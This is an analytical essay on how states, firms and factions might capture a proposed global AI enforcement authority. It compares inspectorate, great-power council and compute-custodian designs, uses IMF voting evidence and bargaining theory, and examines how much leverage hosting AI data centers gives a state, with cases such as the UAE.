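# Which states, firms and factions would be best placed to capture a global AI enforcement authority

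## What would a global AI enforcement authority do, and what would capturing it mean?

A global AI enforcement authority is a proposed international body that would monitor the development of advanced artificial intelligence and stop work that its rules forbid. No such body exists as of December 2026. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose tasks, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), are to assess evidence and build agreement. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Neither step gives anyone the right to inspect a data center or halt a project. *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* (Biometric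 Update) lists the power to enforce among the questions governments have not settled.

Researchers have drawn up detailed designs for a global AI enforcement authority. They worry that a company or state will build an AI system capable of catastrophic harm, and that no government will restrain its own developers while others continue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. This is the case for a global body, but a body strong enough to restrain every developer would also be worth controlling. There is no direct evidence about who could control it, so any answer is a forecast that has to rest on the published designs, on who controls AI's physical inputs today, and on how powerful states have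 treated existing international bodies.

### Why enforcement starts with chips

Developers train a modern AI model by running data through a network of numbers and repeatedly adjusting those numbers until the outputs improve. The final numbers are called the model weights, and there are hundreds of billions to trillions of them, according to Scher and colleagues. In practice the weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips to run it has the model. Biometric Update points out that nobody can recall the weights once they have left the developer's control.

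Chips are much harder to copy or hide. "Compute" usually means the specialized chips on which developers train and run AI, together with the data centers that hold them. Engineers measure a training run by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times as much as GPT-2. Another jump of that size, which he thinks possible by 2030, would need tens of millions of chips of the H100 class (Nvidia's data-center chip of 2022) and about 5 gigawatts of electricity, the output of the largest nuclear plants, so an inspector could find the site.

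The supply chain is narrow as well. Many steps in making AI chips have between one and three manufacturers worldwide, compared with between 6 and 59 for each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, controls. Belfield and his co-authors estimate that only about one chip in 400,000 is a state-of-the-art AI chip, so the controls could leave ordinary electronics alone.

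Belfield defends the nuclear comparison against critics who object that AI is intangible software, arguing that the trained model may be intangible but the process of making it is not. That is a good answer for very large training runs, but it weakens over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, something that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now would take about 4 × 10²² three years later, so smaller clusters would matter. Belfield says his proposals lose much of their point if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, break the link between capability and big data centers.

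An authority would therefore have to keep lowering its thresholds, which would bring more owners under supervision every year, or, as Scher and colleagues propose, restrict research into better algorithms. The power to change the thresholds is one of the things worth capturing.

### An inspectorate

The most familiar design is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. The IAEA sets standards for safeguarding nuclear material, monitors and inspects nuclear sites, and promotes peaceful nuclear research. Of the UN's 193 member states, 178 belong to it. Its Board of Governors can report a breach to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot force a reactor to close, and states decide how to respond. Much of its influence comes from a separate agreement, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which bars parties from exporting nuclear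 material to states that have not accepted the agency's safeguards. The agency's powers also grew slowly. The model agreement for its inspections dates from the early 1970s, some thirteen years after it opened.

Belfield's version is an International AI Agency with the same three tasks: safeguard standards, monitoring and inspection, and the sharing of AI's benefits. National governments would first require companies to report the largest training runs, perhaps later to get approval for them, and to submit models for independent testing. The agency would then harmonize these rules and act as an inspectorate, checking that states enforce them.

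Belfield would build the agency from existing institutions. The government institutes that test AI models would agree on testing methods, the international AI summits would turn those methods into standards, and a permanent secretariat would continue the work between summits. Monitoring would begin by comparing what companies publish with what they promised. Remote checks would follow, using cryptographic methods that confirm how chips are working without revealing the content of the computation. Inspectors would enter data centers only in the last of five phases, and even then they might check only randomly chosen racks for tampering with the monitoring equipment. Belfield would limit inspections this way because companies fear for their trade secrets. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied on those grounds against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention.

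None of this would stop a determined violator. The penalty would come from a second treaty, which Belfield calls a Secure Chips Agreement. Its parties would refuse to export large quantities of advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. He expects the threat to work because chips go out of date within a few years or even months, so a state could not rely on a stockpile for long.

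The agency would issue verdicts but rely on others to enforce them. It would need national regulators to halt a training run, host governments to admit its inspectors, and a few chip-exporting states to withhold supplies when it reported a breach. Belfield also thinks a universal agency is less likely than one made up of American allies without China, one of the two leading AI powers.

### A great-power council

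Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a full agreement to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until researchers can do it safely. The institute is a Californian nonprofit whose researchers regard superintelligence as a threat to human survival.

Under its rules, parties would ban every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a little less than developers were using for strong models in mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and smaller runs would be exempt. Within 120 days, each party would have to move every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth of chips at 2025 prices) into declared facilities open to inspection. After that, nobody could transfer AI chips without the authority's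 consent.

An Executive Council would hold political power. It starts with the United States and China as members and can admit others. The Council acts only by consensus and funds the regular budget. Below it, the Coalition Technical Body serves as the technical secretariat, with a permanent staff of inspectors, engineers and analysts who track chips, review training code and keep the list of permitted training methods. The Council appoints the secretariat's Director-General for four years and can recall them. In an emergency the Director-General can change a threshold immediately, but either member can veto the change, and it lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Either country can also block a monitored run at an individual site, because American and Chinese inspectors must both be there and approve the run in writing before it begins.

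The council would have more power than an inspectorate because it could forbid a training run. But it would own no chips and command no forces. It would rely on member states' intelligence agencies and police to find hidden clusters, and on the members themselves to apply export controls, sanctions and, if those failed, harsher means of disrupting a forbidden project. Most of all, it would need two rivals to keep agreeing. Scher and colleagues say the political will for this does not exist.

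The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* carries a model treaty that would spread control more widely. Article III establishes an International Superintelligence Agency, whose technical staff would have the same seven divisions as the Coalition Technical Body, from chip tracking to research controls. Every party would have a vote in a general conference. The Executive Council would have fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. Most decisions would need a simple majority, and the five permanent members would have no veto. All parties would share the cost, on a scale derived from the UN's. Washington or Beijing could be outvoted, which could never happen under the agreement of Scher and colleagues.

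### A custodian

A third kind of authority would hold the dangerous assets itself. One plan for "multi-sovereign AI deterrence" centers on an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR). States would concentrate most of the world's advanced compute at one or a few sites under its control, starting with existing large training centers. The IOCCR would develop the most capable models there, and states would use them for approved purposes on hardware it tracks.

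The plan models its institutions on the European Coal and Steel Community, through which France, West Germany and four neighbors pooled two industries in the 1950s that had supplied their wars. A strong executive would run the IOCCR, checked by member governments and subject to dismissal by a parliamentary body. Because the IOCCR would control the models and computing power, it could punish states by restricting their access. A minor violation would lose a state access to the IOCCR's best models, and a serious one would lose it access to all advanced models. For the gravest violations, the IOCCR would reduce the state's overall access to computing power.

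Much of the design is meant to limit capture. A minority of member states, perhaps 30 percent, could switch off compute remotely without the executive's consent. That threshold is low enough that a colluding majority could not shield a dangerous project, but high enough that a few states could not shut compute down on a whim. As a last resort, individual states could attack the facilities, which would be located far from cities for that reason.

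A switch that disables chips would not stop a thief who has already copied a model's weights and has chips elsewhere to run them on. A bloc with 30 percent of the votes could also threaten to use the switch in an unrelated dispute.

A custodian would need less from others day to day than the other two forms, because it would have its own machines and models, but it would need far more from them at the start. Governments and companies would have to hand over hardware worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and the custodian would still depend on others for replacement chips, electricity and land. The plan describes private-sector resistance and the dangers of centralizing power as serious remaining obstacles.

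### What counts as capture

An authority is captured when one actor or group gains lasting control of its decisions and uses that control for its own ends, against the authority's mandate. The term comes from the study of domestic regulators, where an industry sometimes comes to control the agency meant to police it.

Capture differs from ordinary influence. If the United States wants a surprise inspection of a foreign data center, argues for it on the fifteen-seat council, promises a few favors, and wins by eight votes to seven, that is ordinary influence, and nothing has gone wrong. But if the same seven states vote with Washington on every inspection for ten years, whatever the evidence, because they depend on the United States for chips, the council has been captured. A rough test is whether the council would have decided differently on identical facts about a different country. If this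 is repeatedly true, the council is following someone's wishes rather than its mandate.

Vetoes are harder to classify. Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, China or the United States may lawfully refuse any proposal, and refusing on honest technical grounds is a proper use of that power. But a member that uses its veto year after year to protect its own forbidden project has captured part of the authority without breaking any procedural rule.

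An authority that faithfully carried out an unfair charter would not be captured under this definition. Belfield, for example, expects critics to object to his chip agreement as some do to the NPT, for unfairly dividing the world into states that may hold a dangerous capability and states that may not. This limits the term, because the founding coalition, the states that write the rules and take the first seats, may obtain in the drafting what others could get later only by capturing the authority.

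Capture also comes in degrees, and an actor's motive and leverage (what it would gain, and what it can withhold) may differ for each.

Blocking means escaping enforcement oneself while the rules still bind everyone else. Suppose a laboratory begins a forbidden training run in a state that hosts a tenth of the world's AI chips. The government objects to the inspectors' visas, then to their equipment, then hints that it may stop admitting inspectors anywhere in the country. The secretariat responds by dropping the site from its inspection schedule.

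Steering means directing enforcement at rivals. For example, three allied governments might supply most of the intelligence the authority uses to choose inspection sites. They could share what they learn about a competitor's data centers but withhold what they learn about their own companies. Each inspection would have a sound reason, but nearly all of them would take place in one country.

Takeover means commanding the authority's powers outright. For example, a custodian's director, security chief and head of computing might all secretly answer to one government. They could announce a security breach, suspend every other member's access, and put the custodian's strongest model to work for that government.

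An actor can achieve one of these without the others. In a two-member council that acts by consensus, either member can block a decision alone, but neither can steer the council against the other. In a larger council that decides by majority vote, a single state's vote cannot block a decision, but a reliable majority bloc of eight can steer the council.

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement could enable some authoritarian abuse. They answer that the present course carries a greater risk, since a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave it in the hands of one to ten people. This is a fair defense of a body that exists to prevent superintelligence, because whoever seized it would gain inspection rights, the power to close other people's projects and a way to exempt their own, but no superintelligence. It is a much weaker defense of a custodian, which would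 already have the most capable models in its own data centers when someone seized it.

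## How can motive and leverage be weighed against each other?

Many governments and firms would gain from controlling an AI enforcement authority, so a forecast of who could capture it has to compare leverage as well as motive. Motive is what an actor would gain from capture, less what it would lose by trying. Leverage is what the actor can grant or withhold that the authority cannot quickly replace. A country whose only AI company faces closure may badly want control of the inspectors but have nothing they need. A firm that makes an irreplaceable machine for chip factories may have a lot of leverage but little motive.

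The best evidence on how motive and leverage combine comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that are running out of foreign currency. In return, the governments promise reforms, such as smaller budget deficits, and the Fund can stop later payments if they break their promises. Economists call this conditionality. The United States has about 17 percent of the Fund's votes, yet many researchers think it gets its way far more often than that share suggests.

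### How a minority member can take control

Randall Stone, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, calls his explanation informal governance. *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (Stone 2008) begins with two common but incompatible views of international bodies. If these bodies have escaped their members' control, it is odd that powerful states keep giving them authority. If they are tools of the powerful, it is odd that weak states join.

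In Stone's account, states create a body like the IMF because they broadly agree about its long-term purpose. The Fund's main shareholders and its staff all want stable finances and open markets, so in ordinary times the staff decide on loans under the formal rules and nobody needs to watch each one. Occasionally the strongest state, the United States, has an urgent interest in one case, such as an ally about to default, and cares more about that case than about the Fund's long-term goals. It then takes temporary control outside the normal procedure. The other members tolerate this because the Fund is worth more to them with the United States in it, but they won't tolerate it too often, since each override makes the Fund less credible and less worth belonging to.

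The bargain takes this form because strong states have trouble making believable promises. A state that would do well on its own cannot credibly promise to obey a rule that badly hurts it, whereas a weak state can, because it would lose more by leaving. Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, describes the result as an exchange over time. Strong states get control when they have intense interests at stake, and in ordinary times weak states get a larger share of the formal votes than their size would earn them. He separates formal power (votes, vetoes and committee seats) from informal power, which is the ability to get results outside normal channels, though doing so has drawbacks. Both rest on structural power, which a state has when it could take an attractive alternative to the organization and hurt the other members by doing so, and which serves the state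 best when it never has to use it.

The Fund's procedures help the United States, which has 17 percent of the votes, to influence the Fund's lending. Only the managing director can propose a loan to the Executive Board, which runs daily business. The Board cannot amend the proposal, because the staff have already agreed it with the borrower, and the Board's votes are almost always unanimous. So whoever shapes the proposal largely decides the outcome. The staff also keep their negotiating papers from the Board, to stop directors leaking the Fund's minimum terms to borrowers. But the American director routinely interviewed the heads of missions to Latin America before and after their trips, and senior US Treasury officials worked on the details of the rescues of Mexico, Russia, Indonesia and South Korea. The Fund's headquarters are in Washington, which makes this access easier.

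A state's influence over an institution depends heavily on how closely it follows the institution's work. At a talk on his 2011 book, summarized by the academic network PONARS Eurasia, Stone said that states opposed to the American position usually abstained, and that Belgium had more clout in the Fund than China because it took part more actively. An AI authority could be influenced in the same way. Its technical secretariat would hold secrets about chips and training code that most members could not see, and a government with private access to the inspectors would know more than the council that supervises them.

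### What the loan records show

Stone tested this on the Fund's records for the 96 countries that had programs between 1992 and 2002. He sorted the conditions into 19 categories, from limits on public debt to privatization, and found that the Fund was checking an average of six categories at each review.

He first estimated which countries got a program. Countries that received American aid were 39 percent more likely to win approval, while aid from other rich countries made no discernible difference. He then used 2,794 observations to estimate the scope of the conditions. In a country with a capable administration and high exposure to financial shocks, a large increase in American aid (one standard deviation) cut that scope by a third. The reduction appeared only where the borrower was at least as exposed as the average program country. Exposure had no effect in countries that received no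 American aid.

This pattern is the strongest part of the evidence. A simple link between aid and easy terms could have many causes, but it is hard to think of another that would work only when the borrower is in trouble and matters to Washington. The 39 percent figure is weaker because it only just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance. In *The International Monetary Fund*, Steinwand and Stone (2007) reviewed the recent quantitative studies and found substantial evidence that major powers influence every stage of the Fund's programs, though Stone had contributed to that literature himself.

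Washington mostly used its influence to make the Fund go easier on its friends, which is closer to blocking enforcement than to steering it against rivals. The Fund's record is therefore good evidence that a leading state can win exemptions, but much weaker evidence that it could turn an AI authority against its competitors.

### The case for formal votes

Some political scientists think this literature exaggerates American control. Copelovitch and Powers (2021) point out in a conference paper, *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics*, that the United States' 16.77 percent of the votes is enough to veto a few constitutional changes, but an IMF loan needs only a simple majority, so the United States can neither pass nor stop one alone. However, it usually agrees with the other big shareholders. Between 1983 and 2003, the five largest (the United States, Japan, Germany,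 Britain and France) had similar voting records toward borrowers in the UN General Assembly, with correlations from 0.75 to 0.94. Apparent American influence may therefore be five allies wanting the same thing and having the votes to get it. When they disagreed, the United States did not always get its way. In 1989, British and German opposition delayed a larger loan to Mexico that the American government strongly supported.

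Copelovitch and Powers tested this with data on up to 159 countries from 1974 onward. A country that moved one standard deviation away from the United States in UN voting was about 3.5 percentage points less likely to start a program. Moving away from the average of the five cut the chance by about 4.5 points, and that model fitted slightly better. When they measured closeness by the treaties countries had joined, the result reversed: countries further from the United States were about 6 points more likely to get a program, and their programs were larger.

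These results weaken the claim that the Fund simply serves Washington's friends, but they weaken Stone's argument less. His main estimates use American aid, and UN voting had no significant effect in his models either. Copelovitch and Powers also do not test his central prediction, that influence appears only when an important borrower is in trouble. Stone measured the scope of conditions, and on that outcome three of their four measures show, as he found, that countries close to the United States got easier terms. In two of those three, the five-country average predicts the terms about as well. Powerful members probably got favors for their friends, but it is much less certain how far the United States could have done so against the wishes of the other four.

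If Stone is right, one state with good access and an active staff might dominate an AI authority's council even with few votes. If Copelovitch and Powers are right, that state would need partners with similar interests, and the two leading AI powers are rivals. Stone's own theory gives another reason to doubt that the Fund's experience would carry over, because he argues that states give wide discretion only to bodies whose members share long-term aims. Where states expect lasting conflict, as in trade, he argues that they keep the body weak, which is why the World Trade Organization mainly judges disputes under existing rules. A rivalry between Washington and Beijing would probably last longer than most trade disputes.

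Weak states have some influence too. Luongo (2025), in *Small State Influence at the IMF Executive Board*, argues that strong states have a virtual veto because they could leave and found a substitute. Small states cannot do that, but they can criticize the body in public, exploit quarrels among the great powers, and trade their cooperation for favors. He studied two African groups of countries whose members take turns holding a Board seat in a fixed order, so who holds it at a given time is close to random. Governments that started IMF programs while holding a seat got more conditions. Luongo thinks they wanted the reforms and could blame the Fund for them, and he finds that their leaders were more popular and did better in elections afterward. If he is right, the number of conditions is an awkward measure of favor, which is a problem for Stone's treatment of fewer conditions as a privilege.

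### Why fallbacks decide the split

An outside option is how well an actor would do if it left or ignored the authority. The bargaining solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950 is a standard way to show its effect. In that solution, each side gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of whatever the deal adds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong state and the other members can together produce a benefit worth 100 by cooperating. Without a deal the strong state would get 30, because it has its own chips and intelligence services, and the others would get 10. The fallbacks add up to 40, so the deal adds 60, and each side takes 30 of that:

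- strong state: 30 + 30 = 60
- other members: 10 + 30 = 40

If a second supplier starts selling chips and the others' fallback rises to 30, the deal adds only 40. Each side takes 20 of that, so the split becomes 50 to 50. The strong state loses a sixth of its share although its own factories, money and army have not changed. Each point added to the others' fallback lowers the strong state's share by half a point. But if the second supplier needs five years to build its factories, the strong state keeps its 60 until then, so the time needed to replace an input matters as much as its importance.

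The same arithmetic explains why members might tolerate an override. If a sudden crisis in the first case raised the strong state's fallback from 30 to 80, it would no longer stay for 60. The others would still get only 10 alone, so they would do better to let it take 85 for the time being and keep 15. If its fallback rose to 95, the two fallbacks would add up to 105, more than cooperation can produce, and no split would keep it in.

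Real bargaining is messier than Nash's solution, which assumes that both sides know each other's fallbacks and keep their deal. Copelovitch and Powers also doubt that good alternatives always help. In their view, the other members of the Fund worried less that the United States would act alone than that it was asking for the Fund's money before using up its own means. A government that can already embargo a rival's chips may face the same objection when it asks an AI authority to act.

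### Leaving, starving or capturing

Instead of capturing an authority, a strong state might leave it, or stay and withhold money, staff and intelligence. Stone writes in *Controlling Institutions* that the United States sidelined the UN Security Council when the Council failed to support American policy in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq, while the IMF became so tilted toward American preferences that it lost much of its legitimacy in poorer countries.

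Much of the difference lies in what each body could offer the United States. It could fight without a Council resolution, though Stone notes that it finds force cheaper and more effective with one. Rescuing a foreign economy alone was harder. After the Mexican rescue of 1995, Congress restricted the Treasury fund that had paid for part of it, but an administration that controlled the IMF could get it to lend other countries' money quickly without a vote in Congress.

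Leaving therefore makes sense for a state that would do nearly as well alone and that the authority cannot hurt from outside. The state exempts only itself, since it cannot steer a body it has left. Starving the authority of resources suits a government that wants nobody restrained, itself included, but does not want to be blamed for walking out. This also frees its rivals, which may be bad for a country with a short lead. If Scher and colleagues are right that the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind, an American government that crippled the inspectors would soon face an unrestrained competitor.

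A state gains from capture when it needs something that only other countries' consent can provide. An American embargo can keep chips out of China, and satellites can photograph Chinese data centers, but neither gives American engineers the right to enter one and read the training code. An authority that China has joined could give them that right, and could give Chinese engineers the same right in the United States. But the other countries would probably withdraw their consent if the capture were obvious. In the first invented example, the others get 10 by leaving, so the strong state can take at most 90. Once they can get 30 by leaving, it can take at most 70.

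The Fund's members did turn away from it, though slowly. Stone wrote in 2008 that most of the countries in the high-profile rescues, and many others, had built up currency reserves to avoid needing the Fund again, and that with hardly any borrowers it planned to cut its payroll by 15 percent. A year later the global financial crisis led members to triple its resources. So a captor may benefit for several years before it suffers the consequences, and may never suffer them in full. I expect the members of an AI authority to react faster, since a government that stopped trusting the inspectors could restart its large training runs within months.

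A state's choice may also change as its position changes. *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, a post on the political science blog The Loop, argues that declining powers lose voting shares, majorities and special relationships with the staff of the bodies they founded, and that special privileges or vetoes might help keep them from leaving. A state could capture an authority while it is strong and abandon it when it starts to lose control.

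### A rating scale

Six questions give a rough scale for comparing candidates' motive and leverage. The cut-offs are judgments, and the answers should be interpreted separately for blocking, steering and takeover.

| Question | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Motive:** how large is the gain? | A convenience | Saves a valuable project | Affects national security or a firm's survival |
| **Motive:** how concentrated is it? | Many actors each gain a little | A few share it | One actor gets most of it |
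| **Leverage:** is the input essential? | The authority can work without it | It works badly without it | It cannot do its main job |
| **Leverage:** how long to replace it? | Under six months | Six months to three years | Over three years |
| **Leverage:** can the actor withhold it without ruining itself? | It loses more than the authority does | It suffers but can bear it | It loses little |
| **Leverage:** whose help does it need? | That of several rivals | That of one or two friendly actors | Nobody's |

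Concentration counts because people work harder for a gain that comes mainly to them. Stone argued in 2008 that private firms had little reason to lobby over the Fund's conditions, since its usual policies already suited them. But *Lobbying for Conditionality*, his paper with Jihye Park, compared American lobbying records with the Fund's conditions and found that programs contained more financial conditions when financial firms lobbied narrowly on banking issues, and fewer when the same firms lobbied broadly. The firms chose when to lobby, so this does not prove that lobbying changed the programs, but it fits the idea that a narrow interest is easier to pursue.

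The threshold for a high replacement time is three years because, if chips age as fast as Belfield thinks, a stockpile would probably not last much longer.

An actor's leverage is limited by its weakest element. A supplier of an essential input has little leverage if withholding it would bankrupt the supplier or require a rival's agreement. Motive is high only when the actor's gain is both large and concentrated, after subtracting what it would lose if others left the authority. Actors with high motive and low leverage usually complain and lobby. Those with high leverage and low motive are easier to overlook, because a supplier that has never shown any interest in the authority may become interested the first time an inspector threatens its business.

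In the 1990s, the United States had a low motive to influence the IMF's ordinary loans, and the staff decided them. In the Mexican and Korean crises its motive was high. Its leverage was medium because, although its money and currency were essential and would have taken many years to replace, a collapse would have hurt its own banks and it needed the other large shareholders to agree. That should have been enough to win exceptions for its friends but not to run the IMF, which is roughly what the loan records suggest. This case helped to shape the scale, so the scale was bound to fit it reasonably well.

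## How much power would hosting the data centers give a state?

A state that hosts data centers would have a good chance of blocking enforcement on its own territory, but little chance of steering the authority elsewhere. It could take over the authority only if the authority kept its own machines in that state. Its power would also depend heavily on its share of the world's compute and on who controls the chips and companies inside the data centers.

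### Where the compute is

The newest estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's inputs through customs records and production data. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18 percent for all other countries. The American share also seems to be rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter that relays Epoch's data, puts it at 60 to 63 percent of new compute in each year from 2022 to 2024 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

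China's figure is less certain. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute, but the range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that about a fifth of China's compute comes this way. Most of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia, and UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* reports that Alibaba Cloud has six data centers in Malaysia.

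Europe hosts very little AI compute. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) put the European Union's 2025 share of the world's high-performance AI compute below 5 percent. All the major AI data centers that European companies and governments have publicly reported appear to have less computing power combined than one Amazon site in Indiana.

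Other countries have large plans but few finished data centers. The Middle East has about 1 gigawatt (GW) of data center capacity of all kinds, with 2.2 GW under construction and another 12 GW planned, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026). Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 GW of announced projects in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. It still forecasts that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will hold only about 11 percent of the world's AI compute by 2030.

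Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Companies often use chips they don't own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use. Several governments can therefore have a claim on the same chips. For example, a Chinese company might train a model on American chips in a Malaysian data center run by a Singaporean firm.

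### What a host can do

A host state can cut the power, seize the equipment, compel the operator or keep inspectors out. Cutting the power is quick where the state owns the utilities. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that officials in the UAE can direct state-owned utilities, while an American project has to deal with several utilities, grid operators, regulators and local governments. They estimate that a 100-megawatt data center with current chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so switching off 1 gigawatt of such data centers would cost their operators around $2 billion a month.

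A host state's threat to cut the power is serious for a company, but it gives the state little leverage over an authority whose job is to stop forbidden training runs, because the authority would want the power off if it discovered one. A host has more leverage over an inspectorate by refusing to act, because the inspectorate relies on national governments for enforcement.

Seizing the data centers would give the host state a one-time gain. Chips and servers make up about 80 percent of the cost of a modern AI data center, and owners replace them every three to six years. The state would probably get no replacements, and it would also lose the updates that keep an AI system competitive. It might still gain a lot if the machines held a strong model's weights, which it could copy.

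A host state can also use its laws to compel the operator. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that even close allies of the United States may have laws that force companies to disclose data or alter their operations. Such a law could make an operator hand its records to the authority or withhold them.

No state has yet had to decide whether to admit AI inspectors, but the nuclear precedents are discouraging. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the NPT the next month, and tested a bomb in 2006. In 2023, Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors, using its right to object to individual inspectors. The agency could protest and report both cases, but it could not force either state to readmit the inspectors.

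### What the operator's home state can do

International law gives a state two main grounds for regulating a data center. Under the territorial principle, it can regulate what happens on its soil. Under the nationality principle, it can regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. An operator's home state can therefore order it to keep records, check its customers or stop serving one of them, wherever the data center is.

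Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, measured how far this second principle might reach, using data on 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated only 18 percent of the projects, but those projects made up 48 percent of the total value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of the value was 56 percent. Projects operated by Chinese companies made up 5 percent of the total value, which is probably an underestimate because China publishes little. Projects operated by companies from the host country made up 11 percent.

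They then added the two kinds of jurisdiction together, using an industry estimate that 54 percent of the world's compute was in the United States. Epoch's newer figure raises the result, even if American law reaches nothing in China:

- Richardson and colleagues: 54 + (46 × 0.48) = about 76 percent
- with Epoch's shares: 72 + (18 × 0.48) = about 81 percent

Both sums are rough because Richardson and colleagues stopped collecting data in 2024 and could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the value. They also stress that turning a legal claim into control depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments. Liu and Turobov (2026) write in *AI supply chain country report* that, for industry in general, neither a firm's headquarters nor activity on a state's territory establishes government control by itself. The two can also differ. Firms headquartered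 in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but activity on Swiss territory accounts for one. Firms headquartered in Vietnam hold one position, while Vietnamese territory hosts four.

If the host state and the operator's home state disagree, the host can act faster. Its police can enter the building the same day, while the home state has to work through the company, by fining it or prosecuting its managers. But the home state has the advantage over a longer period, because the company's headquarters, most of its wealth and often its future chip supply are within its reach. A host might manage to hide one training run from the home state for six months, but would find it much harder to hide it for five years.

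### Does hosting turn into leverage?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues make the most ambitious claim for hosts. They compare a group of countries with a meaningful share of AI compute to OPEC, the cartel of oil exporters, and argue that even a single-digit percentage of the world's supply could let hosts do significant harm if they could credibly threaten to take it offline. They also think a country can more easily regulate and inspect a company that has already invested there than one that serves it from another continent.

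Their own financial model gives this some support. It implies that companies should be willing to pay at least double American electricity prices to open a data center one year sooner. A new site takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. A host that turned hostile would therefore be expensive to replace, and its replacement time would usually count as medium on the previous section's scale.

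The comparison with OPEC is weak in other ways. An oil exporter withholds oil that it owns, whereas most hosts would be withholding machines that belong to foreigners. A government that seizes an oil field can sell its oil for decades, but a data center needs new chips every few years, and the owner can send those somewhere else. The host's advantage over the owner is greatest just after a delivery of chips and shrinks as they age.

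Brookings warns that if much of the American AI industry came to depend on foreign sites, the host states could gain leverage in diplomatic disputes, and that leverage would be hard to undo. It compares this to Taiwan, where chipmaking is so concentrated that the whole industry depends on one island, though it thinks AI data centers are unlikely to become that concentrated. The warning is reasonable, but Brookings makes it at the start of a research project and has not yet measured the leverage. The United States already has 72 percent of the compute at home, so it is a long way from that dependence.

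The European case is harder still. *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026), by the AI governance think tank The Future Society, collects the arguments for a large European buildout and the questions they depend on. Proponents hope to trade space and power for guaranteed access to the best American models. The Future Society says the decisive question is whether Europe would gain such leverage at all. It asks whether developers would have reason to make the trade while chips and models remain foreign, and whether Europe could act as one. It also suggests that some kinds of leverage may appear only above a certain size. The EU plans to triple its data center capacity within five to seven years, but the world's capacity may grow faster, so Europe could meet its target and still lose share.

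When the European Commission enforced its digital laws against American companies, the United States threatened tariffs. If an authority relied on European governments to close an American firm's site, the United States would probably threaten tariffs again.

All three groups of researchers study bargaining between hosts, companies and Washington. An enforcement authority would be in a different position because it would not buy the host's electricity. It would need the host's permission to enter, and the host could refuse without losing any rent from its tenants.

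### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE has done more than any other small country to attract AI data centers. In May 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5 GW campus near Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Its first 200 megawatts were due to start running in 2026, and everything beyond the first gigawatt was still only planned in October, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

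The UAE's strength is electricity. State-backed companies plan the power stations, the transmission lines and much of the demand together. One $6.1 billion project combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with batteries to deliver 1 GW around the clock from 2027, and a new gas plant will supply another gigawatt to data centers. The country needs to build on this scale because Stargate's first gigawatt, at full load, would use almost three times as much electricity as all the UAE's data centers do now.

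However, the UAE depends on the United States for the chips. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a Federal Register rule that took effect in July 2026, lets Emirati government agencies buy advanced American chips without a license. The approval does not cover state-owned companies or contractors. G42 and another firm, Core42, have the same access until April 6, 2027, by which time they must become American companies or apply again. The rule does not define what becoming an American company involves. Several American companies can also import chips for their own sites in the UAE without a license.

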